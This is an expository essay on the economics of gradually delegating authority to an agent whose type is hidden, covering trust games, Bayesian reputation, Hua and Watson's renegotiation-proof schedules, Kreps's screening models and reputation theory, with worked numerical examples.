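# Gradually increasing the authority of an agent whose type is hidden

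## The problem of delegating to an agent whose type is hidden

In economics, a principal delegates when she lets an agent make a decision that she has the right to make herself. Economists apply these terms to shareholders and managers, patients and physicians, banks and borrowers, and firms and new employees. A principal delegates because the agent has time, skill or knowledge that she lacks. The risk is that the agent has different goals or is less able than he seems, and that she finds this out only after he has acted.

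The usual advice is to start with small matters and hand over larger ones as the agent does well. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, treat this as the conventional wisdom but point out that if a manager raises an employee's responsibilities quickly, an employee who means to shirk does better to behave well now and shirk later, when more depends on him. His good record may therefore show only that he is waiting. The theory of gradual delegation is about when starting small is still worthwhile, how fast authority may grow, and how much can be inferred from a good record. Hua and Watson trace this theory back to a model that Sobel published in 1985, in which a lender sets the size of each loan and the borrower may be a friend or an enemy.

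### What the principal cannot see

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided agency problems into two families. In the first, hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does. A patient cannot check how diligent the physician is, and a fire insurer cannot watch whether the owner takes care. In the second, hidden information, the agent knows something that the principal does not. The managers of a plant in a planned economy know what the plant could produce, and the planners do not. Someone buying life insurance often knows better than the company how likely he is to die young.

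Arrow put these last two cases under one heading, which is reasonable for a single transaction. The difference between them matters when dealings are repeated, because what a plant can produce may change from month to month, while a customer's risk will probably be much the same next year. An agent's type is a lasting trait, like the customer's risk, that the agent knows and the principal does not. If everything hidden concerned only the current situation, and situations varied independently, an agent's conduct last month would be no guide to its conduct next month.

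An agent's hidden type may be a motive, such as how much he stands to gain by cheating. It may also be a bias, which *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) defines as a divergence between the agent's objective and the principal's. A biased agent may want every budget a little larger than the principal does without being hostile to her. Or the type may be ability, where the agent means well but gets things wrong. The difference matters for what follows because a disloyal agent can act like a loyal one whenever it suits him, but an incompetent agent can't perform well just by deciding to.

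### The basic model

Time runs in periods. In each period t the principal chooses a stake a(t) between 0 and 1, which measures how much depends on the agent's decision. The agent sees the stake and then either cooperates or betrays, where betrayal means an action that profits him at her expense. The payoffs for each unit of stake are these:

| | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | gains g | earns z |
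| Agent betrays | loses l | earns x |

When the stake is a(t), every entry is multiplied by a(t). The principal sees afterwards what the agent did, so there is no hidden action. She can't see the agent's x, the temptation to betray, which is his type in the basic version.

This game is close to the one Hua and Watson analyse. In theirs, cooperation gives both sides the same payoff and a betrayal ends the relationship; here the principal can end it by setting the stake to zero from then on. Watson's earlier *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses a version in which two partners doubt each other and set the stakes jointly, whereas here only the principal doubts the other player.

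### The rule for a single period

Suppose first that there is only one period. Call the agent trustworthy if he will cooperate when he gets the chance, and let p be the probability that the principal puts on this. Delegating at stake a brings her, on average,

a × [p × g − (1 − p) × l],

and keeping the decision to herself brings zero. The bracket is positive or zero exactly when

p ≥ l / (g + l).

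With l = 9 and g = 1, the threshold is 0.9. A principal who thinks the agent 80% likely to be trustworthy expects to lose 1 per unit of stake (0.8 − 1.8), and one who is 95% sure expects to gain 0.5.

The sociologist Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, stated the same rule as a bet: place trust if the odds p/(1 − p) exceed l/g. One of his cases is a telephone call to Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 within half an hour, because a yard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without cash. The manager arranged the payment in minutes, with nothing signed. Coleman remarks that the manager knew precisely what he could lose and only roughly what he could gain. If the future business was worth £20,000 to the bank, the manager had to be about 91% sure of the shipowner; if it was worth £2,000, about 99% sure.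 (The two values are illustrations; Coleman gives none.)

The threshold does not depend on the stake. The stake multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it changes the size of the expected payoff but not its sign. In a single period, the rule therefore gives the principal no reason to start small. A principal above the threshold should delegate the full stake, and one below it should delegate nothing, because even a smaller stake would have an expected loss.

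A model can produce small stakes by assuming that losses grow faster than the stake. If the loss were l × a², a principal with p = 0.8, l = 9 and g = 1 would do best at a stake of about 0.22. But she would choose the same stake in every later period if nothing else changed. For the stake to rise, either her probability or the agent's prospects must change between periods.

The rule also assumes that the principal can put a probability on the agent's type. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who cannot. She knows that the agent always wants a higher action than she does, by some amount between zero and a known limit. If she wants the best protection against the worst case, her optimal rule is the one she would use if she were certain that the bias was at the limit. An agent with almost no bias therefore gets no more discretion than the most biased agent possible. The principal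 would gain a lot from learning the agent's type, but she has no way to do so in a single period.

### Authority that the principal can take back

The model lets the principal reset the stake every period. Whether real principals can do this depends on what they have given away. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who is too busy to study a proposal approves it anyway, since the subordinate knows more and his interests are close enough to hers. The subordinate then has real authority, while the superior keeps formal authority.

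Their model puts a value on the principal's formal right to decide. The principal learns what the available projects pay with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. Her best project pays her B. The agent's favourite pays her αB on average, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how well their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she expects E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB if she keeps the right to decide, and e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B if she gives it away. Holding both efforts fixed, the difference is E × e × (1 − α) × B, so the right matters only when both are informed and they disagree. If E and e are one half and α is 0.6, it is worth a tenth of B.

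However, an agent whom the principal can overrule has less reason to gather information. Suppose his own favourite project gives him a benefit of b, hers gives him 0.6b on average, and the probability E that she is informed is one half. Each unit increase in his own probability of being informed is then worth 0.5b to him if she has formal authority and 0.7b if he does. Aghion and Tirole therefore find that giving the agent formal authority increases his effort but reduces the principal's control.

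Most delegation inside an organisation leaves the formal right to decide with the superior. She can take back a subordinate's control by reversing his decision or by reviewing proposals she used to approve without looking. The exception is a contract that gives the agent an irrevocable right to a particular decision, in which case the model's a(t) cannot simply go back down. Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent may act without approval and the principal can stop him afterwards at a cost, so she intervenes only when a lot is at stake. Their examples are impeachment and corporate takeovers.

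Being able to revoke authority gives the principal only limited protection. She can prevent future losses, but she can't recover what she lost in the period when the agent betrayed her. And because she can always take authority back, her promise to grant more of it later binds her only if she would be worse off for breaking it. Economists study such promises as relational contracts, which are agreements that no court enforces.

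A principal may also delegate small decisions for reasons other than gradualism. Aghion and Tirole show that when she delegates to keep the agent willing to take part, she should hand over the decisions that matter little to her and a good deal to him, even if she knows his type.

### Values, accuracy and reach

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal knows α. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It is about delegating decisions to AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any agent that maximises expected utility. The principal is unsure of the agent's values (how closely its aims match the principal's), its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (which problems and options are open to it).

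How closely aligned the agent must be depends on how much the principal means to delegate. She can sensibly hand over every possible decision only if, on learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would adopt its ranking of the options. Herrmann and colleagues prove this under some technical conditions. The requirement amounts to near-perfect alignment, but she can accept much less for a limited class of decisions.

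Their box examples show the trade-off. Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening is worth 2 on average, so she opens. Bob can rule out one wrong value before deciding, which gives him better information, but he overvalues every payoff by 4 or undervalues it by 3, and Alice cannot tell which. Across the twelve equally likely cases, Alice averages about 1.92 if Bob decides. His knowledge almost makes up for his skewed values, and she should still decide for herself. (The published score for Bob omits two correct decisions that the accompanying table lists. Restoring them narrows the gap and leaves the verdict alone.)

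In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can reach more boxes. Alice can reach three, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. Bob can reach those and two others, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If each opens only the boxes worth opening, Alice gets 0.67 per reachable box and Bob gets 1.9. Alice would still gain by delegating even if Bob charged her a fee of 1.2, a mild form of misalignment. In the basic model, values and accuracy affect p, while reach affects g and l.

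Herrmann and colleagues end by sketching a repeated version, in which the principal tries both delegating and not delegating and tracks the results. In their early simulations, she converges on the better choice. They call this unsurprising and reasonably warn that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. For gradual delegation, the most important limitation is that the agent in the sketch follows a fixed policy, so he never behaves well now in order to gain more authority later.

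### What repetition adds

Let the agent put weight d, between 0 and 1, on next period's payoff relative to this period's. This is the discount factor. Cooperating forever at the full stake earns him z + dz + d²z + …, which adds up to z/(1 − d). Betraying earns x once and nothing afterwards. He therefore prefers to cooperate whenever

x ≤ z / (1 − d).

With z = 1 and d = 0.9, the limit is 10. An agent with x = 5 would betray in a one-period game, because 5 is more than 1, but cooperates in a lasting relationship. Hua and Watson show that every type above the limit must betray at some point, so repetition cannot make an agent with x = 15 trustworthy. The principal does not know which of these two agents she has.

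She learns by Bayes' rule. Suppose that a trustworthy agent always cooperates and an untrustworthy one cooperates with probability q. After one period of cooperation her probability rises from p to

p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If p starts at 0.6 and q is one half, three good periods raise the probability to 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. That clears the 0.9 threshold, even assuming that an untrustworthy agent would certainly betray at the full stake. If q is 1, the probability stays at 0.6 however long the record gets, and if q is 0, a single act of cooperation raises it to 1. The strength of a record as evidence therefore depends on q, which the agent chooses. Economists call the current probability that the agent is trustworthy its reputation.

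The two extremes have names. In a separating equilibrium, as Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, defines it, different types choose different actions, so that the action reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium all types choose the same action and the observer's belief stays where it began. Either kind of behaviour can follow a small first stake. Take the agents with x = 5 and x = 15, and z and d as before:

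- Separation: the principal holds the stake at 0.1 for good. The agent with x = 15 earns 1.5 by betraying today and 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.45 by waiting a period, so he betrays today. The agent with x = 5 compares 0.5 from betrayal with 1 from cooperating forever, and cooperates.
- Pooling: the principal sets 0.1 today and 1 from tomorrow on. The agent with x = 15 still earns 1.5 by betraying today, but 0.1 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.6 by waiting. He cooperates today, exactly as the other agent does, and betrays tomorrow at the full stake.

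Both examples treat the schedule as fixed. If the principal could revise it, she would be sure of her agent after seeing cooperation under the first schedule, and would want to raise the stake to its full level at once. An untrustworthy agent who foresaw this would cooperate until then, so the schedule would no longer separate trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones.

Each side's best plan thus depends on the other's. The standard way to handle this is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply after every history, given that player's beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs after an action that has zero probability in equilibrium. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), this is why such games often have many equilibria.

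The textbook chapter *Signalling* describes a simple case in which workers of high and low ability can get a degree that teaches them nothing useful. In one equilibrium, employers would infer nothing from a degree, so nobody gets one. In another, employers assume that anyone with a degree is able, so the able workers get one and earn 5.5, while the rest earn 2. The trust game also has multiple equilibria. For a single set of numbers, Hua and Watson construct one in which every untrustworthy agent betrays in the first period and another in which none does so for about thirty periods. Justifying a particular speed of delegation therefore requires a reason to pick one equilibrium over the others, in addition to the payoffs.

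### Type, payoffs and contract

Most results about gradual delegation assume stationarity, meaning that something stays the same from period to period. The term can refer to three things.

The type is stationary if the agent's motive, bias or ability never changes. Hua and Watson assume this, since chance fixes x once, before the relationship begins. The payoffs are stationary if a unit of stake always carries the same g, l and z, and a given type always faces the same temptation. They can change even when the agent's type does not, for example when an outsider starts to offer him larger bribes. The contract is stationary if the principal offers the same stake and rewards in every period for as long as the agent cooperates. Starting small makes the contract non-stationary by design, even when the type and payoffs are stationary.

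The principal may also change the agent's type herself. In *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, she can shift the agent's bias, at a cost, through training, culture and internal controls. If she does this halfway through a relationship, the earlier record is evidence about a bias the agent no longer has.

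## How small early stakes separate trustworthy from untrustworthy agents

Suppose only the stake changes between periods, while the agent's type and the payoffs stay fixed. An untrustworthy agent, whose temptation x is above z/(1 − d), will eventually betray the principal whatever she does. She can influence when he does so and how much is at stake. Starting small exposes him early only if he would rather take a small gain now than wait for a larger one.

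### How fast the stake can grow

Consider an agent who is deciding whether to betray in period t or one period later. Betraying now earns him x·a(t). Waiting earns him z·a(t) from cooperating today and x·a(t+1) from betraying tomorrow, which he discounts by d. He is indifferent when

x·a(t) = z·a(t) + d·x·a(t+1),

which rearranges to

a(t+1) / a(t) = (x − z) / (d·x).

He betrays now if the stake grows by less than this factor and waits if it grows by more. If it grows by exactly this factor until it reaches 1 and then stays there, he is indifferent between betraying in any period up to the one in which it reaches 1, and he would not wait past that period.

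Suppose, for illustration, that z = 1, d = 0.9, and the agent has either x = 5 or x = 20. Cooperating forever at the full stake is worth 10, so only an agent with x = 20 ever wants to betray. The critical growth factor for that agent is 19/18, or growth of about 5.6% per period. At that rate, the stake takes about 43 periods to grow from a tenth of full authority to full authority.

If the principal raises the stake by 10% a period instead, it reaches its maximum after 25 periods. The untrustworthy agent can get 2 by betraying at the start or about 3.7 by cooperating until the stake is full, so he waits. If she raises it by only 3%, he betrays immediately, but she then takes 78 periods to give a trustworthy agent full authority. With g = 1, a trustworthy agent is worth 10 to her if he has full authority from the start. If he starts with a tenth of it, he is worth about 1.4 at 3% and about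 1.9 even at the critical rate, so separating the types early loses her most of his value.

The trustworthy agent's critical factor is 4/4.5, or 0.89. He would gain by betraying early only if the stake shrank by more than 11% a period, so he cooperates on any rising path. More generally, the factor is above 1 exactly when x is above z/(1 − d), the threshold that separates untrustworthy agents from trustworthy ones.

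The critical rate depends heavily on how tempted the agent is:

| Temptation x | Critical growth per period | Periods from a tenth to the full stake |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.0% | 230 |
| 15 | 3.7% | 64 |
| 20 | 5.6% | 43 |
| 30 | 7.4% | 33 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 25 |

The most tempted agents are the easiest to expose. They earn little by cooperating compared with what they could take, so they gain little by waiting unless the stake grows quickly. The hardest to expose is the agent with x = 11, who is only just untrustworthy and is nearly content to cooperate forever. A principal who wants every untrustworthy agent to betray at the outset must raise the stake slowly enough that this agent does so too. If the stake grows by more than 1/d − 1 per period, here 11.1%, no agent betrays early.

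All this assumes an agent who looks ahead and knows the schedule. An agent who simply betrays once the stake passes a certain level would give no warning below that level, however slowly the stakes rose.

### If the principal can commit to a schedule

Now suppose the principal can announce a schedule and commit to it. The two agents are the same as before, with g = 1 and l = 9, and she believes the agent is trustworthy with probability 0.4. If she hands over the full stake at once, her expected payoff is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 9 = −1.4.

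She can do better with a schedule that grows at the critical rate. The untrustworthy agent is then indifferent about when to betray, so a tiny change in the schedule will lead him either to betray in the opening period or to cooperate until the stake is full. In the first case, the best such schedule starts at a stake of about 0.32 and takes 21 periods to reach 1, and she expects about 0.4 from it. In the second, the best one starts at about 0.47 and takes 14 periods, and she expects about 4.5.

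The second figure is much larger even though the untrustworthy agent betrays the principal when the stakes are highest. Until then, she benefits as much from his cooperation as she would from a trustworthy agent's, and the loss comes late enough for discounting to shrink it. So a principal who can commit does not necessarily want to learn the agent's type early. Hua and Watson report a similar result. If the principal's loss per unit of stake is smaller than every untrustworthy agent's temptation, then in the equilibrium she likes best, all of them wait before betraying her.

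Early exposure also has a limit that late betrayal lacks. An untrustworthy agent will betray at once only if a trustworthy agent's cooperation is worth at most x/z = 20 times the opening stake to the principal. If it were worth more, the untrustworthy agent would prefer to keep cooperating too. The principal loses 9 times the opening stake if betrayed. If p is the probability that the agent is trustworthy, early exposure is therefore profitable only if 20p > 9(1 − p), or p is above about 0.31. Making the first stake smaller doesn't help, because it reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

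Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* characterises the efficient schedules that two partners can commit to, meaning those where no type of partner could do better without another type doing worse. Under these schedules, the partners generally start with small stakes, and the types separate quickly. Two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the beginning.

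### Why she would change the schedule

Both of the schedules in the example give the principal a reason to abandon them.

On the schedule where the untrustworthy agent betrays immediately, the principal is tempted to speed up after a first period without betrayal, as she was with the constant small stake in the basic model. Sticking to the schedule is then worth about 5.6 to her, while moving straight to the full stake is worth 10. But betraying at once earns the untrustworthy agent only 6.4. If he expects the full stake tomorrow, he can get about 18.3 by cooperating today, so he cooperates, and the principal can no longer learn his type from the first period.

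On the other schedule, the principal has the opposite temptation, which is to delay raising the stake. Both types of agent cooperate for 14 periods, so she learns nothing and still puts probability 0.4 on the agent being trustworthy when the stake is due to reach 1. Her expected payoff from going ahead is −1.4, so she would rather keep repeating the previous period, when both types cooperated. An untrustworthy agent who expects her to stall has no reason to wait for the full stake.

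A principal who can't commit needs a schedule that she will still want to follow after each period of good behaviour. Economists call such a schedule renegotiation-proof. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, analysed these schedules for two-sided partnerships, and Hua and Watson later analysed them for a principal who sets the stake alone.

### A schedule she has no reason to change

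In Hua and Watson's model, the principal chooses the stake each period and is not bound by her earlier plans. The agent's temptation is drawn from a continuum. Some agents have temptations below the limit for trustworthiness, and the rest have temptations spread over an interval that begins strictly above it.

They show that in any equilibrium with some delegation, more tempted agents betray no later than less tempted ones. So at every point, the marginal agent is the most tempted of those who still cooperate. The equilibria otherwise vary widely, and include counterparts of both schedules above and of one in which the stake rises so fast at first that every untrustworthy agent strictly prefers to wait.

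To narrow these down, Hua and Watson introduce a condition called alteration-proofness. At the start of any period, the principal may propose that, from the next period on, play continue as if from another point in the current plan. She might skip ahead or stall by going back a step. The proposal is feasible only if this period's stake gives exactly the right agents a reason to betray now, so that her beliefs next period match the point where play resumes. A plan is alteration-proof if no feasible proposal would make her better off.

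In every plan that passes, trustworthy agents never betray. The stake rises each period by the marginal agent's critical factor until the last untrustworthy agent has betrayed, then stays at its maximum. If the stake grew more slowly than this in a period when nobody was due to betray, or fast enough that everyone strictly preferred to wait, the principal could improve on the plan. The marginal agent becomes less tempted over time, and less tempted agents need slower growth, so the increases get proportionally smaller.

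It remains to work out how quickly the untrustworthy agents drop out. Write V(t) for what the principal expects from period t onwards. If she stalls, she repeats last period's stake, at which everyone still present will cooperate. She earns g·a(t−1) and is back where she was one period later. For stalling not to tempt her, it must be that

V(t) ≥ g·a(t−1) + d·V(t), or V(t) ≥ g·a(t−1) / (1 − d).

The option of skipping ahead similarly puts a ceiling on V(t), because if the rest of the plan is worth too much to her, she will want to get there sooner. When periods have a fixed length, several alteration-proof equilibria can fit between the floor and the ceiling. Hua and Watson's main theorem is that they all converge to a single path as the periods become shorter.

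That path is fairly simple. Let time be continuous, with discount rate r, so that d = e^(−r) over one unit of time, and let cooperation at the full stake be worth 1 per unit of time to each side. If the marginal agent has temptation x, the stake grows at the rate

r − 1/x,

which is the indifference condition again with very short periods. The principal's expected payoff is always a(t)/r. This is what she would get from an agent she was sure of, if she kept the stake where it is forever.

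This value also determines the rate of betrayal. Let h be the rate at which untrustworthy agents betray, as a share of all the agents still present. When betrayed, the principal loses l·a(t) directly, along with a relationship worth a(t)/r. The growth of the stake must exactly offset this risk, so its growth rate must equal h × (1 + r·l).

But h is also the rate at which the agent's reputation grows, because reputation rises only as untrustworthy agents drop out. The stake therefore always grows 1 + r·l times as fast as reputation, in proportional terms, and both reach 1 together. If R(t) is the probability that the agent is trustworthy, then

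a(t) = R(t)^(1 + r·l).

Hua and Watson give a version of this formula for uniformly distributed temptations and l = 1. The general formula follows from their equations for any distribution the theorem covers. With r = 0.1 and l = 9, the exponent is 1.9. A principal who is 40% sure the agent is trustworthy then hands over about 18% of full authority, rising to about 38% if she is 60% sure and 65% if she is 80% sure.

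Under the single-period rule, by contrast, a principal with l = 9 and g = 1 delegates nothing until she is 90% sure that the agent is trustworthy. She can delegate much earlier when stakes rise gradually, because most untrustworthy agents are waiting for larger stakes and only a few would betray her at any one moment. If betrayal causes her no direct loss (l = 0), the exponent is 1 and the stake equals the agent's reputation. She still starts small because she wants untrustworthy agents to cooperate for a while before they betray her.

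### How long it takes

The starting stake depends only on r, l and the agent's initial reputation. The time to reach full authority also depends on how temptations are distributed. In one of Hua and Watson's cases, r = 0.1 and l = 1, so the limit for trustworthiness is a temptation of 10. A third of agents are trustworthy, and the temptations of the others are uniform between 10.01 and 30. Their formulas give a starting stake of about 0.30, which takes about 83 units of time to rise to full authority. The stake grows at 6.7% per unit of time at first and hardly at all near the end.

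If only a fifth of agents are trustworthy, the starting stake falls to 0.17 and the climb takes about 149 units. Greater initial doubt makes the principal begin lower and go more slowly. But if the worst temptation is 60 and not 30, with the share of trustworthy agents unchanged, the starting stake stays the same and the climb takes only about 44 units. This looks odd until one remembers that very tempted agents are also the least willing to wait. (A remark in the paper suggests that the climb gets longer, but the formal proposition and the formula both make it shorter.)

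Most of the 83 units are needed to screen out agents who are barely untrustworthy. Raising the lowest untrustworthy temptation from 10.01 to 12 cuts the climb to about 31. Hua and Watson also consider the case with no gap between trustworthy and untrustworthy temptations. Every untrustworthy agent still betrays eventually, but at any point some haven't yet, and the climb never ends. The stake may even level off below its maximum, unless the players can agree to switch to a better equilibrium or the principal can choose to raise the stake to its maximum once few untrustworthy agents remain.

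Hua and Watson explain why the principal still raises the stakes gradually when she can revise her plan very often. Under the Coase conjecture, a monopolist selling a durable good would like to charge eager buyers a high price first and cut it later, but if she can change the price quickly, she ends up charging a low price from the start. The principal has less reason to rush because she loses from a betrayal, whereas the monopolist still earns something when she sells cheaply to an eager buyer. The principal also earns something from cooperative agents while the stake is low, but the monopolist earns nothing from buyers who are waiting for a lower price.

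The result depends on who can change the plan. Hua and Watson give this power entirely to the principal. If the agent could dictate changes, the stake would start higher and rise at a rate that kept the principal's expected payoff at zero until all the untrustworthy agents had betrayed. Requiring both sides to agree would be a weaker condition, since the principal sometimes wants to stall when no type of agent does. In another equilibrium, the principal never delegates anything because she expects betrayal. Ruling it out requires the further argument that everyone would prefer to switch to one of the other equilibria.

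### When both sides have hidden types

In Watson's two papers, each partner is either good or bad and can betray the other. Time is continuous, and there is only one kind of bad partner. Watson treats the path of the stakes as given and interprets it as the partners' joint choice. Hua and Watson regard this as a weakness because the partners negotiate the path outside the game. In their own version, each alternative the principal considers is an equilibrium of the rest of the game.

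The two papers differ in whether the partners can reopen the agreement. When they can, Watson finds that a strong renegotiation condition selects a unique equilibrium, in which the partners start small. He contrasts this with the quick separation that commitment makes possible. Separation is slower under renegotiation because, as in the numerical example, the betrayals have to be spread out. Otherwise, a single period of good behaviour could reassure the surviving partners so much that they would jump to full stakes.

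Watson also finds that stakes rise and types separate faster when both sides have hidden types than when only one does. A plausible explanation is that waiting is riskier, because a bad partner who holds out for higher stakes may be betrayed first. This risk affects him much as heavier discounting of future payoffs would, so he would betray early even if the stakes were rising quickly. The slower one-sided case applies when the principal cannot betray the agent.

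### When cooperating is a cost to the untrustworthy agent

So far the untrustworthy agent has gained something from each period of cooperation. *Screening for Mr. Good Bob* (Kreps, 2018), a draft written for discussion, assumes instead that he loses from it. Each period, Alice decides how far to engage with Bob, and Bob treats her well or badly. A good Bob gains 1 from treating her well, while an evil Bob loses 1 and does it only for the chance to treat her badly later, when he gains B and she loses A.

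Kreps also allows for a Bob who dislikes treating Alice either well or badly. Alice can screen out all such Bobs by asking whether they want to deal with her at all, since they would rather be left alone. An evil Bob will say yes, so she needs rising stakes to handle him.

For an agent who loses by behaving well, the critical growth factor is (B + 1)/(d·B), which is the earlier formula with z = −1. For B = 20 and d = 0.9, this is growth of about 16.7% a period, against 5.6% before, so the stake can go from a tenth of its full level to the full level in 15 periods instead of 43. Such an agent won't behave well for long, so the principal can raise the stake much faster and still expose him. She can also profit from exposing him at once, however unlikely it is that Bob is good. In the earlier model, she couldn't do so if the probability that Bob was good was below about 0.31.

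The order of betrayal is also the reverse of that in Hua and Watson's model. The evil Bobs with the smallest B betray first, because what they could eventually take is small relative to how unpleasant pretending is. Those with a larger B wait longer. The order in which agents betray therefore depends on whether those who mean to betray find behaving well pleasant or unpleasant.

Kreps lets Alice fix the entire schedule in advance and allows several evil types at once. Her best schedule then has one stretch for each evil type. The stake grows at a constant rate within each stretch, and the fastest growth comes first. In one of his examples, the three types have B equal to 3, 10 and 100, and the stake grows by about 48% a period for eight periods, by 22% for the next four and by 12% for the last three. During each stretch, one type is indifferent about when to betray.

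If Bob is indifferent about when to betray Alice and A is larger than B, she wants him to betray her immediately, while the stake is small. If B is larger, she prefers that he wait until the stake has grown, because he treats her well in the meantime. With a single evil type, her payoff is therefore lowest when B equals A. Bob is easy to expose when B is very small, and patient enough to be useful for a long time when B is very large.

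Alice can do worse against a mixture of evil types than against any one of them, because a schedule that suits one type is wrong for another. In an example with A = 7 and an even chance that Bob is good, 70% of the evil Bobs have B = 3 and the rest have B = 25. Alice's best schedule is worth 3.12 to her. If all the evil Bobs had B = 3, she could get 3.23, and if they all had B = 25, she could get 3.59. (Kreps prints 3.277 for the B = 3 case, but his formula gives 3.227.)

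Kreps acknowledges that the assumption of commitment invites scepticism. One defence is that Alice may be an employer who deals with many Bobs over the years and wants to be known for keeping to her announcements. Without some such reason to keep to the schedule, she would be tempted to change it. If A exceeds B, she wants to go directly to the full stake once Bob passes the first test. If B exceeds A, she has learned nothing from the first period, so she wants to start the schedule again.

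He sketches a solution for the case of a single evil type. Evil Bob betrays Alice in the first period with some probability and otherwise behaves like a good Bob. A good first period then raises Alice's confidence only enough to make the next step of a slower schedule her best choice. Her expected payoff is lower, but she no longer wants to depart from the schedule.

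## How rising stakes restrain an agent who imitates a trustworthy one

A principal who can commit to a schedule for raising the stakes may gain more by letting an untrustworthy agent wait for a larger stake than by exposing him at once. The theory of reputation explains why he imitates a trustworthy agent while he waits, and what the principal can gain from this when she can't commit.

### Reputation as imitation

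The theory grew out of a puzzle about chain stores. A chain has a shop in each of several towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market does. The game theorist Reinhard Selten pointed out that if everyone knows the chain's payoffs, fighting the first few rivals won't deter the others, though one would expect it to. In the last town the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market. A price war in the town before that would therefore deter nobody, so the chain shares the market there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

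Kreps and Wilson (1982) found in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a small doubt about the chain's type is enough to change this. In their model, rivals think the chain may be strong, meaning that it gains from fighting. A weak chain, which loses from fighting, then fights early rivals to pass for a strong one. Suppose a rival gains 0.5 if the chain gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights, and the chain is strong with probability 0.1. Rivals stay out until only three towns are left. When the next rival opens, a weak chain fights with probability one third, and a fight raises the probability that the chain is strong from 0.1 to 0.25. Even if the chain had only a one in a thousand chance of being strong at the start, rivals would stay out with more than ten towns to go.

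*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) finds the same pattern with a different source of uncertainty. A firm's rivals suspect that it may be what economists call a commitment type, which follows a rule, such as always fighting, whatever it costs. Rivals can use the firm's past conduct to predict its future conduct only if they have some such suspicion. When they do, a reputation is worth more to the firm the more encounters lie ahead and the more weight it puts on them.

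The argument carries over to delegation. Suppose the stake stays at 1 and both sides know when the relationship will end. The agent is either committed to cooperating or would betray the principal in the final period. With g = 1 and l = 9, she delegates in that period only if she is at least 90% sure that he is committed. One period earlier, she needs to be only 81% sure, because an uncommitted agent can cooperate just often enough that she expects cooperation with probability 0.9 and, if she gets it, enters the final period 90% sure that he is committed. With n periods left, the requirement is 0.9ⁿ, so a principal who is only 40% sure delegates in full when at least nine periods remain.

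However, the uncommitted agent must also want to be trusted again. With z = 1 and d = 0.9, an agent with x = 5 does, because he gets 5 by betraying the principal now and 5.5 by waiting a period first. An agent with x = 20 gets 20 by betraying her now and 19 by waiting, so he has no reason to protect his reputation if the stake stays constant. To make him imitate a trustworthy agent, the principal must raise the stake by at least the critical growth factor derived earlier.

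Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers people whose motives are uncertain and who can show that they are reliable only through their actions. An enemy builds credibility as a friend does, by supplying accurate information or useful services. He continues until the stakes are high enough that he gains more by betraying the principal than by keeping his credibility. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

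### A principal who knows the right decision

In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) work out how the stakes should rise to keep such an agent honest when the principal knows what ought to be done but depends on the agent to do it. In one of their examples, a manufacturer who understands demand recommends a price to a retailer, who then sets the price himself.

In each period the right decision is 0 or 1, with equal probability and independently of earlier periods. The principal sees the right decision and sends the agent a message, which may be a lie. The agent then chooses a number. The principal's loss is the squared distance between that number and the right decision, multiplied by the stake. An unbiased agent always chooses his best estimate of the right decision, so he is a commitment type. A biased agent prefers a number that is higher by b, and he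 plans ahead. The agent is biased with probability r. After each period, both sides learn the right decision and what the agent chose.

The stakes over the whole relationship add up to 1, and future losses count as much as present ones. So the principal can choose when the important decisions come, but she can't take them away from the agent.

She can help the agent only if he believes her, and he believes her only if she has no reason to lie. Let w be the total probability, across both types, that he takes the biased action. When the right decision is 1, telling the truth costs her w × b² per unit of stake on average. If she says 0 instead, an unbiased agent chooses 0 and a biased one chooses b, and her average loss is w × (b − 1)² + (1 − w). The truth is at least as good exactly when

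w ≤ 1/(2b).

For example, when b = 1, a biased agent who hears 0 chooses 1, so she can correct for his bias by understating the truth. She is tempted to do this whenever he is more likely than not to take the biased action. Above the limit, the agent ignores her message and guesses one half (plus b if he follows his bias), which adds a quarter per unit of stake to each side's loss. If b is less than one half, the limit is above 1, so she always tells the truth.

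### Two periods, step by step

Suppose there are two periods, and the principal defers a share s of the total stake to the second. A biased agent has no reason to protect his reputation in the second period, so he always takes the biased action then.

In the first period he compares two losses. If he takes the biased action, he gets exactly what he wants now, but she learns that he is biased and tells him nothing afterwards, which costs him s/4. If he restrains himself, he loses (1 − s) × b² now, and then learns the truth in the second period and uses it as he likes. He is indifferent when s/4 = (1 − s) × b², or

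s = 4b² / (1 + 4b²).

A biased agent would show his bias at once if the deferred share were smaller. A larger share would put more of the total in the second period, when he is certain to follow his bias.

It remains to find how often he restrains himself. After good behaviour, the probability that he is biased must be no higher than 1/(2b), or the principal will not tell him the truth in the second period. By Bayes' rule that probability is (r − w)/(1 − w). Setting it equal to the limit gives

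w = (r − 1/(2b)) / (1 − 1/(2b)).

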